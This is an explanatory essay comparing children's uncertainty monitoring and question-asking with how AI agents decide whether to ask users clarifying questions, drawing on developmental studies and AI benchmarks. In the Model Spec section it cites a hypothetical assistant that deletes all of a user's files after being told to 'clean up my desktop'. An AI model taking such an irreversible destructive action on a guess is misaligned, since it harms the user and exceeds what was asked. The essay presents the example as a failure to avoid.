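In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012) gave preschoolers a sorting game adapted from research on monkeys. The children, about four and a half years old on average, gave blue presents to one cartoon mouse and pink presents to another. The presents came in 20 shades, and those in the middle were hard to tell apart. A child who was unsure could hand the present to a helper, who always passed it to the right mouse.

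The 17 children in the analysis asked for help most often on the hardest shades, where they also made the most mistakes. But they asked across roughly the middle third of the range, which Beran and colleagues consider less efficient than what adults and monkeys usually do. This may still have been sensible, because a child who asked gave up little more than a chance to see a happy face, and every fifth present earned a sticker whether or not the child had sorted it correctly. When asking has so little downside, it makes sense to ask whenever there is any real doubt.

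Both studies varied how difficult the choice was, but neither varied the consequences of a mistake. They therefore support only part of the rule, namely that children ask more when they are less certain. They don't show whether a child would ask more if a wrong guess meant losing the toy for good. Such incentives may have little effect on what young children say, since rewards for caution did not stop children under seven from claiming to recognize a mostly covered picture.

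Infants also seem to have some idea of when another person is the right source of information. *I don't know but I know who to ask* found that 12-month-olds turned to the better-informed of two adults, and only when they needed information. Gweon and Schulz studied 16-month-olds who could not get a toy to work. Asking for help is more useful if the infant is doing something wrong than if the toy is broken, and the infants' requests for help depended on which explanation was more likely.

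### Searching for something only the user knows

AI agents that can search the web face a similar choice between looking for more information themselves and asking the user. In the *DiscoBench* test by Tao and colleagues, the agents often kept searching when only the user could help.

One task concerns a game by Chongqing Pathea Games that "won an award". Two of the company's games have won awards, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. An agent can find both by searching the web, but it can't find out there which one the user has in mind. The agent must next find the publisher of an earlier game in the series, and it will find a plausible one even if it picked the wrong game. Nothing later in the task reveals the mistake. A wrong guess therefore does more harm when more steps depend on it.

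Tao and colleagues compared nine models at 146 ambiguous points that all of them reached. They counted more than three searches without a question as heavy searching:

| Model | Guessed after 0 to 3 searches | Guessed after heavy searching | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26% | 42% | 32% |
| Hunyuan 3.0 Preview | 24% | 53% | 23% |

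Agents that searched and then asked succeeded much more often, but this exaggerates the benefit of asking, because the agents chose when to ask and a simulated user always had the missing clue. The claim that heavy searching is worse than guessing right away is also weak, because agents probably searched more where the task was harder, and the difference is only about 5 percentage points.

Searching before asking makes sense because the agent may find that only one candidate fits, and otherwise it can name the candidates in its question. Each of the nine models asked before searching at no more than seven of the 146 points. Searching becomes a problem when an agent has found two candidates that fit equally well and keeps looking for a tiebreaker that isn't on the web.

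A reminder to watch for ambiguity raised the average share of correct final answers from 28.6% to 33.7% across ten models. That gain is modest, given that five of the models did 27 to 40 points better on unambiguous versions of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as often after the reminder and completed more of the individual steps, but its share of correct final answers fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

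In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) draw a related distinction between two reasons an AI system may be uncertain. It may not know a fact, or it may not know what the user means, and a clarifying question helps only with the second. To estimate how unsure a model is about the user's meaning, they have it simulate several conversations in which a user answers a clarifying question, then calculate the entropy of the resulting intentions. In four of six combinations of model and task, this estimate was better than the other measures they tried at predicting which requests would benefit from a question. An agent would still have to consider how serious a mistake would be.

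### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Tests with simulated users show what agents can do, but not how often they ask real users for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

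"Clarification" is a broad term here. When Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping, only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, which may not have involved an ambiguous instruction. The rest included requests for test results, passwords or approval.

In 32% of interruptions, the most common kind, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something. A question from Claude might have prevented some of these. Users made another 17% of interruptions because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

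Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Counting the questions can't settle this, because it doesn't show what would have happened without them.

### What developers ask of their models

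Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. It considers an agent's ability to recognize its own uncertainty a safety property that complements external controls such as restricted permissions.

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the defaults in the first version. In a summary of the 2025 version, thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* quotes a later guideline: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The new wording gives the model an alternative to asking, which is to state its assumptions.

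The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) is more specific about agents. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. This advice is close to the expected regret rule because it focuses on actions that would be wrong under another reading, but OpenAI doesn't specify how sure the assistant should be. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the document. The main changes concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do, so the advice on clarifying questions has probably stayed much the same.

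### Reasons not to ask

Many ambiguous requests have one reading that is much more likely than the others. Zhang and Choi give the example "She's from Boston", which hardly ever refers to Boston, Georgia. In their tests with GPT-3, a now very old model, clarification raised the share of correct answers by 18 points when every reading of a question counted equally, but by only 10 points when the readings were weighted by how people understood the questions. Asking about everything therefore looks more useful in tests that give rare readings the same weight as common ones.

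A question also interrupts the user, who may be busy or away. If the agent can't continue without an answer, a five-minute task may sit unfinished overnight. The right number of questions also depends on the person. Zhang and Choi suggest that a system should ask often when the stakes are high and rarely when time is short. They test systems with a fixed limit, such as one question for every ten requests, so each system must save its questions for the requests where they would help most.

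Experienced users of Claude Code seem to prefer fewer requests for permission. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who have used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to supervise by watching the work and stepping in, instead of checking every step beforehand. Anthropic uses this evidence to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. The evidence comes mostly from programmers, who can usually test the agent's work and undo it.

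Some users also don't know what they want until they see a draft. A person who asks for "a short speech for Anna's retirement" may have no view on whether it should be funny, but will know within seconds of reading a funny version. The agent can learn more about what this person wants by showing them a draft than by asking questions.

### Alternatives to asking

An agent that decides not to ask can make a wrong guess less harmful. The simplest way is to state its assumption: "I deleted the four finance reports from 2023 and left the other 16 old reports." This makes it realistic to assign leftover reports a penalty of 1. Without the message, the user might assume the job was complete and find out much later that it wasn't. The message is far less useful if the agent has deleted all 20 reports, because the user then learns about the assumption too late.

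The agent can also do the part of the task that is right under every reading. Here it can delete the four finance reports and ask about the other 16 in the same message, so the question delays only part of the work. This relies on the agent having thought of every plausible reading. If the user meant only the two reports they named, the agent will have already deleted the other two finance reports by mistake.

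A third option is to replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. In the earlier example of the folder that a client will open tonight, wrongly leaving reports in place carries a penalty of 10. If all three readings are equally likely, deleting only the finance reports has an expected regret of 6.67, and deleting more is no better. But the agent could move all 20 old reports to a private archive. Having to ask for some of them back might carry a penalty of 0.5 for the user, about the same as answering a question. Archiving therefore has an expected regret of 0.33, so the agent can act without asking.

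If correcting a mistake takes the user no more effort than answering a question, it is better for the agent to act first, because the user only has to make that effort when the agent is wrong. But the user has to notice the mistake in time. If the agent archives a report the user still needs, and the archive empties itself before the user looks for it, the user can't get the report back.

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications too, and it could see only part of each customer's system. An agent could therefore save many of its questions until just before an irreversible step. Reversible mistakes can still waste a lot of time, as when an agent works for a day from a misunderstood instruction.

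Finally, the agent can offer two versions. This suits a letter that could be formal or friendly, or a chart that could show monthly or yearly sales, because an AI system can quickly produce a second version and the user can quickly see which one is right. People in the bar experiment did something similar when they listed every drink on a short menu. They asked more often when the menu was long, and an agent should also ask if the user would have to read two 30-page reports to find the difference.

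## How children choose informative questions

An agent that decides to ask about the old reports must also choose which question to ask. "Only the finance ones?" and "Everything from before 2025?" take the same effort to answer, but the agent will usually learn more from the answer to the first. By about age five, children can often tell which of two questions is more useful, but they rarely come up with useful questions themselves until years later.

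### Expected information gain

A question's expected information gain (EIG) is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Here H is the entropy over the hypotheses. Suppose a player has to find one of eight equally likely animals, so H starts at 3 bits. If four of the animals can fly, "Can it fly?" leaves four animals, or 2 bits, whatever the answer, so the question yields 1 bit. "Is it the dog?" has a 1/8 chance of a "yes", which ends the game, and a 7/8 chance of a "no", which leaves seven animals, or 2.81 bits. On average 2.46 bits remain, so it yields only 0.54 bits.

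Yes-or-no questions allow a shortcut if each hypothesis implies a definite answer. Their EIG depends only on p, the probability of a "yes":

EIG = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Probability of "yes" | EIG in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.47 |

How informative a question is depends on the combined probability of the hypotheses it covers rather than their number. If one animal has a probability of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, asking about the likely one yields 0.88 bits of information, while asking about a feature that two of the unlikely ones share yields 0.72.

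The same applies to the reports. With the posteriors from strong sampling (0.83, 0.13 and 0.03), "Only the finance ones?" yields 0.65 bits and "Everything from before 2025?" yields 0.21. The open question "Which ones do you mean?" would remove all 0.77 bits of uncertainty if the user answered clearly, but Twenty Questions allows only yes-or-no questions.

### From counting questions to measuring them

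In a 1966 experiment based on Twenty Questions, Mosher and Hornsby divided children's questions into constraint-seeking ones, about a feature that several possibilities share, and hypothesis-scanning ones, about a single possibility. They also gave children aged six to eleven a task without pictures, in which the child had to find out why a man's car had gone off the road and hit a tree. Younger children tended to test one story at a time, such as that the man had swerved to avoid an animal, while older children asked whether the crash had something to do with the weather. One child described the plan as "to eliminate big things quickly".

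Many later studies found the same trend with age, and researchers came to treat constraint-seeking questions as the better kind. Ruggeri and Lombrozo (2015) point out in *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search* that this is usually but not always true. A hypothesis-scanning question also divides the possibilities into two groups, but one group has only one member. When only two equally likely candidates remain, the two kinds of question are equally good. When one candidate is much more likely than the rest, testing it directly can be better.

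A question can also sound broad but test only one explanation. If only one remaining explanation involves a bus, "Was it something to do with the bus?" is no more informative than "Did he miss the bus?" In an experiment by Ruggeri and Lombrozo, about half of the young adults' questions that tested a single explanation had this broad-sounding form, compared with 5% of the youngest children's. The young adults had apparently learned what a good question sounds like, and sometimes used that form when it gave them no extra information.

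Counting question types misses such cases, so researchers began to calculate the expected information gain (EIG) of each question. Nelson and colleagues did this in 2014 with children aged eight to ten, who picked their questions from a list. The children were fairly good at finding questions that split the possibilities evenly. They did best when the game resembled real life, such as when half the people in it were men and half were women.

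### Why was the man late?

Ruggeri and Lombrozo examined whether children change the kind of question they ask when the probabilities change. In two studies, they tested 287 children aged about 7 to 11 and 160 young adults aged 17 or 18, all at schools in Livorno, Italy.

In the first study, 104 of the children and 70 of the young adults saw ten cards, each with a reason why a man might have been late for work. They had to find the true reason with as few yes-or-no questions as possible. Some heard that all ten reasons were equally likely. Others saw cards showing how many of 40 late arrivals each reason explained. Two reasons explained 10 each, four explained 4 each, and four explained 1 each.

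When all the cards are equally likely, asking about one card yields 0.47 bits on average, and a constraint-seeking question yields 0.72 even if it covers only two cards. (Ruggeri and Lombrozo give 0.15 for a single card, but that is the gain after a "no".) When the probabilities are unequal, asking about a single reason can yield more than a constraint-seeking question. Asking whether the man forgot something at home, one of the two common reasons, yields 0.81 bits, while asking whether a dog was involved, which covers two of the rare reasons, yields 0.29.

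Here is the share of questions that were constraint-seeking:

| Age group | Reasons equally likely | Some reasons much likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Younger children (about 7) | 32% | 15% |
| Older children (about 10) | 27% | 12% |
| Young adults | 59% | 44% |

Young adults asked far more constraint-seeking questions than children did, but the probabilities affected how often people asked them by about the same amount at every age. Psychologists call this kind of adjustment adaptiveness. Among the youngest children alone, the effect was not quite statistically significant.

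The shift was sensible, but it didn't always lead to better questions. In the two common reasons, the man had forgotten something, either at home or in his car. "Did he forget something?" therefore had an even chance of a "yes" and would have yielded a full bit of information, more than any question about a single card. Still, players with the unequal cards lost much less information by testing one reason than players with equal cards did, and their chance of winning at once was 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 10.

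Children also used the frequencies less precisely. When young adults with the unequal cards began by testing a single reason, they picked one of the two common ones 88% of the time, compared with about 45% for both groups of children. Ruggeri and Lombrozo suspect that children relied on their own experience, because many first asked whether the man had been dropping his children off at school.

In the second study, the other 183 children and 90 young adults heard that a man was late for work, a boy was late for school or an alien was late for "the supreme reunion". They had no cards, so they had to think of the possible reasons themselves. The full answer had three parts. In the likely version, there was a traffic jam because of an accident caused by a driver who ran a red light. In the unlikely version, someone had to wait for a plumber because a broken pipe had flooded the house.

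This was much harder. Only 26 of the 96 younger children found the full answer, compared with 82 of the 90 young adults. Among participants who found it, constraint-seeking questions made up 5% of the younger children's questions, 16% of the older children's and 30% of the young adults'.

Players also adjusted their questions to the answers they received. After a "no" to a constraint-seeking question, 57% of their next questions were constraint-seeking, compared with 23% after a "yes". After a hypothesis-scanning question, 20% were constraint-seeking if the answer was "no" and 6% if it was "yes". This is reasonable, because a "yes" to "Was it something to do with transport?" leaves fewer explanations to test, while a "no" to "Was it traffic?" rules out the most likely explanation and leaves many less likely ones. But the analysis included only players who had received both answers to the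 same kind of question. For constraint-seeking questions, this excluded 73% of the youngest children, so the result may not hold for children who rarely ask such questions.

### Picking the better of two questions

These studies required children to make up their own questions. A child may do badly because she doesn't know which question would help or because she can't think of one. To separate these two causes, Ruggeri, Sim and Xu (2017), in *Why is Toma late to school again?*, gave preschoolers ready-made questions.

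Children read a picture book about Toma, a monster who is often late for school. Each page gave the reason he was late on one day, such as waking up late or not being able to find his shoes. Then Toma was late again, and two of his friends competed to find out why. One asked a constraint-seeking question, which covers several reasons at once, such as whether Toma was late because he couldn't find something. The other asked about a single reason. Pictures showed which reasons each question covered and how often each reason had occurred. The children then said which friend would find out first.

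The first three experiments included 168 five-year-olds and four different patterns of reasons:

| Toma's earlier reasons | Constraint-seeking question | Question about one reason | Children who chose the better question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reasons, one day each | 3 of 6 days, 1.00 bit | 1 of 6 days, 0.65 bits | 70% |
| One reason on 5 of 8 days | 2 of 8 days, 0.81 bits | 5 of 8 days, 0.95 bits | 73% |
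| One reason on 5 of 8 days | 6 of 8 days, 0.81 bits | 5 of 8 days, 0.95 bits | 70% |
| One reason on 3 of 10 days | 4 of 10 days, 0.97 bits | 3 of 10 days, 0.88 bits | 72% |

The first two rows show that children did not simply prefer one kind of question. In both rows, the better question was also the one more likely to get a "yes", so children might have chosen it for that reason. The third row rules this out, because most children rejected the constraint-seeking question even though it was more likely to get a "yes". The last row rules out a preference for whichever reason had occurred most often.

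About 70% is well above chance but far from perfect. If 40% of the children knew the answer and the rest guessed, 70% would get it right.

A fourth experiment with 100 children aged three to five added a second step. Those who chose the better question heard that the answer was "no", saw the remaining reasons and chose again. In some versions, the better kind of question changed between the two steps. The older half of the children chose correctly 66% of the time at the first step, and the younger half 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Of the 58 children who got the first step right, 69% also got the second. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that even some three- and four-year-olds can adapt their questions to the answers. The evidence for the younger half is suggestive at best, because only 25 of them got the first step right, of whom 17 also got the second.

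So by five, many children can recognize an informative question, but composing one is much harder. In a 1982 experiment by Herwig, none of the questions that five-year-olds made up in a guessing game were constraint-seeking, and under 20% of first and second graders' questions were. When they could choose between two ready-made questions, five-year-olds picked the constraint-seeking one 46% of the time and the older children about 60%. Five-year-olds would do about as well by guessing, so this result is weak evidence that children recognize good questions before they can ask them, though it is often cited for that claim. The picture books provide better evidence because the better question was sometimes constraint-seeking and sometimes not.

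To ask a constraint-seeking question, a child has to find a feature that some of the candidates share, work out which ones have it, know a word for it and use that word in a question. A guess such as "Is it the dog?" requires only the name of something in view. Ruggeri and Feufel found that children and adults asked more constraint-seeking questions when the cards carried names such as "dog" than when they carried names such as "dalmatian", perhaps because the more general names made shared features easier to think of. In a 2013 study by Legare and colleagues, four- to six-year-olds who could sort objects flexibly, first by color and then by pattern, asked more effective questions.

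### Searching without words

If young children's main difficulty is finding the words, they should do much better when they can point. Swaboda, Meder and Ruggeri (2022) tested this in *Finding the (Most Efficient) Way Out of a Maze* with two games that have the same mathematical structure.

In the first game, 124 children aged four to seven had to find which of eight monsters would switch on a music machine. The monsters differed in three features. For example, there might be two shapes, four patterns and eight colors, so that half of the monsters were square but only one was blue. Asking about a shape would then give 1 bit of information, a pattern 0.81 bits and a color 0.54 bits. In the second game, the same children lifted cards covering the passages of a maze to find the open path. The maze had two passages at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third, with one open passage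 at each level. Lifting a card at the first level therefore gave as much information as asking about a shape. Children gave up one sticker for each question they asked or card they lifted.

Children made more informative choices in the maze than in the monster game. The youngest did about as well in the maze as the seven-year-olds, but performance in the monster game improved with age, and by age seven the difference between the games had disappeared.

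The maze may be a flawed test of search, because a path through it starts at the level with two passages. A child who just follows the path from its beginning makes the best choice every time without thinking about information. In the next, more convincing experiment, another 135 children played the monster game with three cards that showed all the shapes, patterns and colors, and could point to the cards instead of speaking. They did as well as children had in the maze. More than half of the four-year-olds pointed every time, compared with a tenth of the seven-year-olds. Some children did something in between, saying just "Blue!" and letting the experimenter finish the sentence.

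With the cards, children did not have to put their questions into words, but they could also see how the monsters differed. Seeing the differences, and even practicing the features' names beforehand, was not enough for children to do better than chance when they had to ask out loud. In two further experiments, 100 children aged four to six saw similar displays over a video call and asked their questions aloud. Between 5% and 13% of them began with the best kind of question, depending on the display. A child who named one of the 14 shapes, patterns and colors at random would have done so 14% of the time.

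Swaboda and colleagues conclude that young children struggle with Twenty Questions mainly because they have to put questions into words. But in the pointing experiment, the experimenter also asked first whether the child wanted to know about the monster's shape, pattern or color, and only then which one. This reminded the child that shape and pattern were worth asking about. The video-call experiments left out both this prompt and the pointing, so the loss of either could explain why performance fell.

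Another experiment shows that children's difficulty can't be only with words. *Preschoolers' information search strategies* (Chai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which 67 children aged four to six had to find out what lives on a faraway planet. They had 16 cards with pictures of animals and plants, which the experimenter had sorted into groups within groups, such as owls within birds within animals. The answer was one of these groups. Children pointed to one card at a time and learned whether that animal or plant lived on the planet. They gave up a token for each card.

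Children needed an average of 10.75 cards. A computer program that picked cards at random needed 7.44, and one that always picked the most informative card needed 4.44. Children did worse than the random program largely because they kept checking cards after only one possible group was left, whereas both programs stopped there. Up to that point, children had used an average of 6.28 cards, which is fewer than the random program but still well above the most informative one.

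Chai, Xu and colleagues also excluded all the other cards whose answers the child could have worked out. This lowered the children's average to 4.03, about the same as the best program's, but it also lowered the random program's to 4.61. In this game, nearly any card that gives the player new information is about as good as any other. Ten of the children had guessed the answer before they could be sure of it, which further lowered the children's average. For both reasons, 6.28 is a fairer measure of how well the children searched.

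The game also gave children no way to ask about a whole group at once. Chai, Stanciu and Ruggeri (2023), in *Efficient Detectives in the Sandbox*, let children do this without words. At a beach resort, 76 children aged three to seven looked for a treasure in one of 16 buckets of sand. They could give up a sticker to use a "radar", a piece of cardboard that covered one, two, four or eight buckets and made a sound if the treasure was under it. They could dig in only one bucket.

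In the first round, with no clues, 59% of children started with the largest radar, which has an expected information gain (EIG) of 1 bit. They used 5.0 radars on average, while a player who halves the possibilities each time needs four. In the second round, flags marked buckets where other children had supposedly already found treasure. Some children saw flags on every other bucket, and the rest saw them on all but one. Half of the children who saw only one unflagged bucket started with the smallest radar.

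This looks like the shift that Ruggeri and Lombrozo found in older children's questions, but it appears at an age when children rarely ask constraint-seeking questions. But only ten of the 19 children who started with the smallest radar put it on the unflagged bucket. The other nine checked a flagged bucket, which should have been empty. Some may have thought the flags marked good places to look. The clue was hard to interpret because children had to reason that a treasure someone had already found would no longer be there.

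An earlier study, which Chai and colleagues also describe, gave children an easier clue. Children aged three to five looked for an object hidden in one of four small boxes, which were inside two large ones. They could open only one large box, but could shake the boxes first. Children who had learned that the object was equally likely to be in any small box shook the boxes before opening one more often than those who had learned that it was usually in a particular small box.

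### Evidence that systematic search comes late

However, Tilmann Betsch, a psychologist who studies how children make decisions, told the science publication Scientia that children master some parts of decision making early but "spectacularly fail at others until the age of 12".

In a typical experiment in this field, a child looks up clues before choosing between options, such as houses that might contain treasure. A good player gives more weight to the clues that are right more often. In *Children's application of decision strategies in a compensatory environment*, Betsch, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) gave a computer task of this kind to 44 children aged five to six, 39 aged nine to ten and 31 adults. The best strategy was to multiply the value of each clue by its reliability and add up the results. Most adults appeared to use it. None of the younger children and fewer than a third of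 the older ones used a strategy that took account of the probabilities. In *From perception to inference*, Betsch, Lindow and colleagues (2021) cite similar results from lotteries, where children under ten also tend to neglect probabilities.

These findings could well be consistent with the picture-book experiments, in which five-year-olds made good use of how often Toma had overslept, because the tasks require different things. The answers to questions about Toma are always true, and a child only has to see which question divides the pictures more evenly. In Betsch's experiments, a clue can be wrong. The child has to remember how reliable each clue is, look up the right ones and combine several that may disagree.

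The researchers also measure success differently. Ruggeri and colleagues test whether a group of children does better than chance on one or two choices. Betsch and colleagues try to identify the strategy each child uses across many decisions. If 70% of a group choose the better question, the group passes the first test even if few of the children would be consistent enough to pass the second.

Betsch's method may also underestimate children. *Sonification and visualization of predecisional information search* (2018) reanalyzes earlier data in which children's searches had looked unsystematic. Standard methods assume a person uses the same strategy for every problem of the same type, so a child who switches between several sensible strategies can appear to have none.

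Newer experiments have simplified the task. In *Children Adapt Their Information Search to Goal and Statistical Structure* (Török, Domberg and Ruggeri, 2025), 105 children aged three to six predicted which of two monsters would win a contest. Long-armed monsters were good throwers and long-legged monsters were good jumpers, and the child could look at either the arms or the legs. Children began to choose the relevant limbs more often than chance between the ages of four and five. *Pre-Decisional Information Search in 2- to 4-Year-Olds* (Serko, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that even younger children selected the relevant clues in a simplified search for a hidden reward.

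Neither result refutes Betsch, since knowing that arms matter for throwing is a different skill from giving a clue that is right 80% of the time more weight than one that is right 60% of the time. The two sides also disagree less about older children than they might seem to. In Ruggeri and Lombrozo's first study, ten-year-olds asked no more constraint-seeking questions than seven-year-olds and often ignored the frequencies printed on the cards. The evidence for early ability comes mostly from tasks that give children questions to choose from, show them the possibilities and track what each answer rules out.

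### Do children calculate?

Ruggeri and colleagues think it unlikely that preschoolers calculate EIG, even though it predicts their choices well. Children would not need to, because the EIG of a yes-or-no question with a definite answer always rises as the probability of a "yes" gets closer to one half. A child who prefers the question that divides the pictures most evenly will therefore make the same choices as one who calculates EIG, so no experiment with such questions can tell the two apart by their choices.

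Ruggeri and Lombrozo suggest a rule that takes even less effort. Under this rule, people check whether one hypothesis is sufficiently more likely than the others. If so, they test it directly, and if not, they ask a question that narrows down the possibilities. A child can follow this rule by noticing whether one explanation seems much more likely than the rest, without listing every possibility or knowing exact probabilities.

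If "sufficiently" means a probability of more than one half, the first part of the rule always gives the best yes-or-no question. For example, in the book where Toma overslept on 5 of 8 days, oversleeping has a probability of 0.625. A question that covers oversleeping and other reasons has a more than 0.625 chance of a "yes", and one that leaves out oversleeping has at most a 0.375 chance, so neither can be closer to one half than asking about oversleeping alone. With this threshold, the rule also predicts what most five-year-olds chose in all four rows of the picture-book table.

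The second part of the rule is less reliable, because a constraint-seeking question can be less informative than a question about a single reason. Suppose Toma was late on 10 days, 4 times because of oversleeping and once for each of six other reasons. Asking about oversleeping would yield 0.97 bits, while a question that covered two of the other reasons would yield 0.72. A child who prefers even splits should ask about oversleeping, but a child who asks about a single reason only when its probability is above one half should ask the broader question. A picture book with these numbers could help show which rule children follow, although a child with a threshold below 0.4 would also ask about oversleeping.

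Children may also assign different probabilities from those in the book. Ruggeri and colleagues note that a child might come to think of Toma as a chronic oversleeper and put the chance that he overslept again far above 5 in 8. An experimenter who calculates EIG from the book would then be using the wrong numbers for that child, even if the child chose the expected question.

Children were about as accurate when two questions differed by 0.09 bits of EIG (72% chose correctly) as when they differed by 0.35 bits (70%). If they were roughly estimating EIG, they should have made more mistakes when the questions were nearly equal. The result fits a simple rule better than a rough calculation, though Ruggeri and colleagues caution that their samples may have been too small to reveal such an effect.

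## Getting an AI system to choose informative questions

A program can calculate the expected information gain (EIG) of every question it considers and ask the one with the highest EIG, so it doesn't need a child's shortcuts. Language models don't necessarily do this by themselves, and older ones often asked questions whose answers they could have worked out. Researchers have therefore built procedures around the models to calculate EIG.

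### Models playing without help

In 2023, Bertolazzi and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the kind of Twenty Questions game that psychologists use with children. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that language models play such games badly and have trouble adapting their questions to earlier answers.

*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) made the game less restrictive. One model had to identify an everyday object, such as an abacus, by asking another model up to 50 questions of any form, without a list of candidates. Llama 3.3 identified 39.4% of the 858 objects. It often got stuck on one kind of question, for example asking whether the object was made in Ohio, then in New York, then in Germany.

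Simple rules helped a lot. When the researchers stopped Llama from asking the same type of question twice in a row, it found 80.0% of the objects. When they allowed only direct guesses and open questions, such as "What is it made of?", it found 97.4%. GPT-4o improved from 64.1% to 98.5% under this second rule. So Llama could ask good questions but rarely did without the rule, when only 5.9% of its questions were open. Among human players, two of the researchers found the object in 96.3% of their games, and two volunteers in 88.8%.

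Hutson and colleagues also used another model to measure how far each answer shifted the probabilities of properties such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". When this measure was one standard deviation higher, games were 43% shorter. Some of this correlation may come from the objects, since a distinctive object can produce answers that shift the probabilities a lot and also be easy to guess. A lucky answer can also raise the measure, because it is based on the answer the player got, whereas EIG averages over the possible answers.

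Tests of newer models are still somewhat discouraging. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) had 15 models, including GPT-5 and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, play a 20-question game about the physical properties of objects, and found a gap between models and people. But each model could write at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) per question, which may have left the reasoning models little room to reason. In *Re-Search*, where the hidden object is a research idea, the early questions largely decided the outcome. A bad start is hard to overcome because models in long conversations tend to commit early and rarely recover from their mistakes.

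### Comparing answers from five models

In Twenty Questions, the player knows what kind of thing to look for. With an ambiguous request, an agent first has to find the possible readings. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, do this indirectly. They assume that different models will give much the same answer to a clear request and different answers to an ambiguous one. Their procedure has six steps:

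1. Five models from different developers answer the request.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. If four models agree and one does not, the entropy is 0.72 bits, just enough to count as a sign of ambiguity.
3. Another model judges whether the request lacks essential information. If it disagrees with the entropy result, a further model decides.
4. If the request needs clarification, a model writes three questions about different missing details and makes up a user's answer to each.
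5. The five models answer the request again, once for each question and its made-up answer, and the program recalculates the entropy.
6. The program picks the question with the largest drop.

In the example of the old reports, each answer could be a list of files to delete. Suppose three of five models list the four finance reports and the other two list all ten reports from 2023. The entropy of their answers is then 0.97 bits. If all five list the finance reports after the question "Only the finance ones?" and a made-up "yes", the entropy falls to zero, so the question scores 0.97.

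Step 4 tries only one made-up answer per question, whereas EIG is an average over every answer the user might give. When the three readings have probabilities of 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03, a made-up "yes" to "Only the finance ones?" leaves one reading and removes all 0.77 bits of uncertainty. So does a made-up "yes" to "Everything from before 2025?", although that answer is very unlikely. The two questions therefore get the same score, even though their EIGs are 0.65 and 0.21 bits.

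The models may also disagree because some of them lack a fact, and asking the user won't help with that. Step 3 should catch some of these cases. The two judgments conflicted on 52% of the requests that Yang and colleagues used for training, so neither is very reliable alone.

The procedure takes up to 25 model calls for a single request. Yang and colleagues mainly run it in advance, to produce examples for training a small model that then needs only one call. On three test sets, a small model trained on questions chosen by the drop in entropy asked about the right missing detail 55%, 72% and 62% of the time, compared with 43%, 51% and 45% when the training questions were chosen without regard to entropy. Running the whole procedure on every test request gave 52%, 68% and 58%, so the extra calls brought no advantage over the trained model.

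### Checking the list of hypotheses

Choudhury and colleagues' procedure runs during the conversation and has the model write out its hypotheses. In Twenty Questions, the model lists about 15 candidates. It then checks each one against all the earlier answers, and the program removes those that conflict. Next, the model proposes 15 questions and estimates, for every candidate, how likely each answer would be. From these estimates, the program calculates EIG in a form that looks different from the usual one but gives the same result:

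EIG = H(answer) − Σ P(h) × H(answer if h is true)

The first term is the uncertainty about what the answer will be. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the player knew the right hypothesis. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player has to identify a man born in the 20th century from candidates including Barack Obama, Hugh Laurie and Elvis Presley.

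| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the person is known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

A program that only looked for an even split would rate the question about metal almost as highly as the one about Europe. But hardly anyone could answer the metal question, even knowing who the man was, so the answer would help very little in identifying him.

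The researchers also tested versions of the procedure with one part changed. These are the success rates for GPT-4o, an old model by now, on 100 targets of each kind:

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| By itself | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| By itself, after some written reasoning | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Its own pick from the proposed questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
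| Highest EIG, candidates not checked | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Highest EIG, candidates checked | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The fourth row shows how much the results depend on the list of candidates. For animals and things, calculating EIG from unchecked candidates worked worse than not calculating it. The model often listed candidates that earlier answers had ruled out. In one game, GPT-4o-mini learned that the person was male and then suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis.

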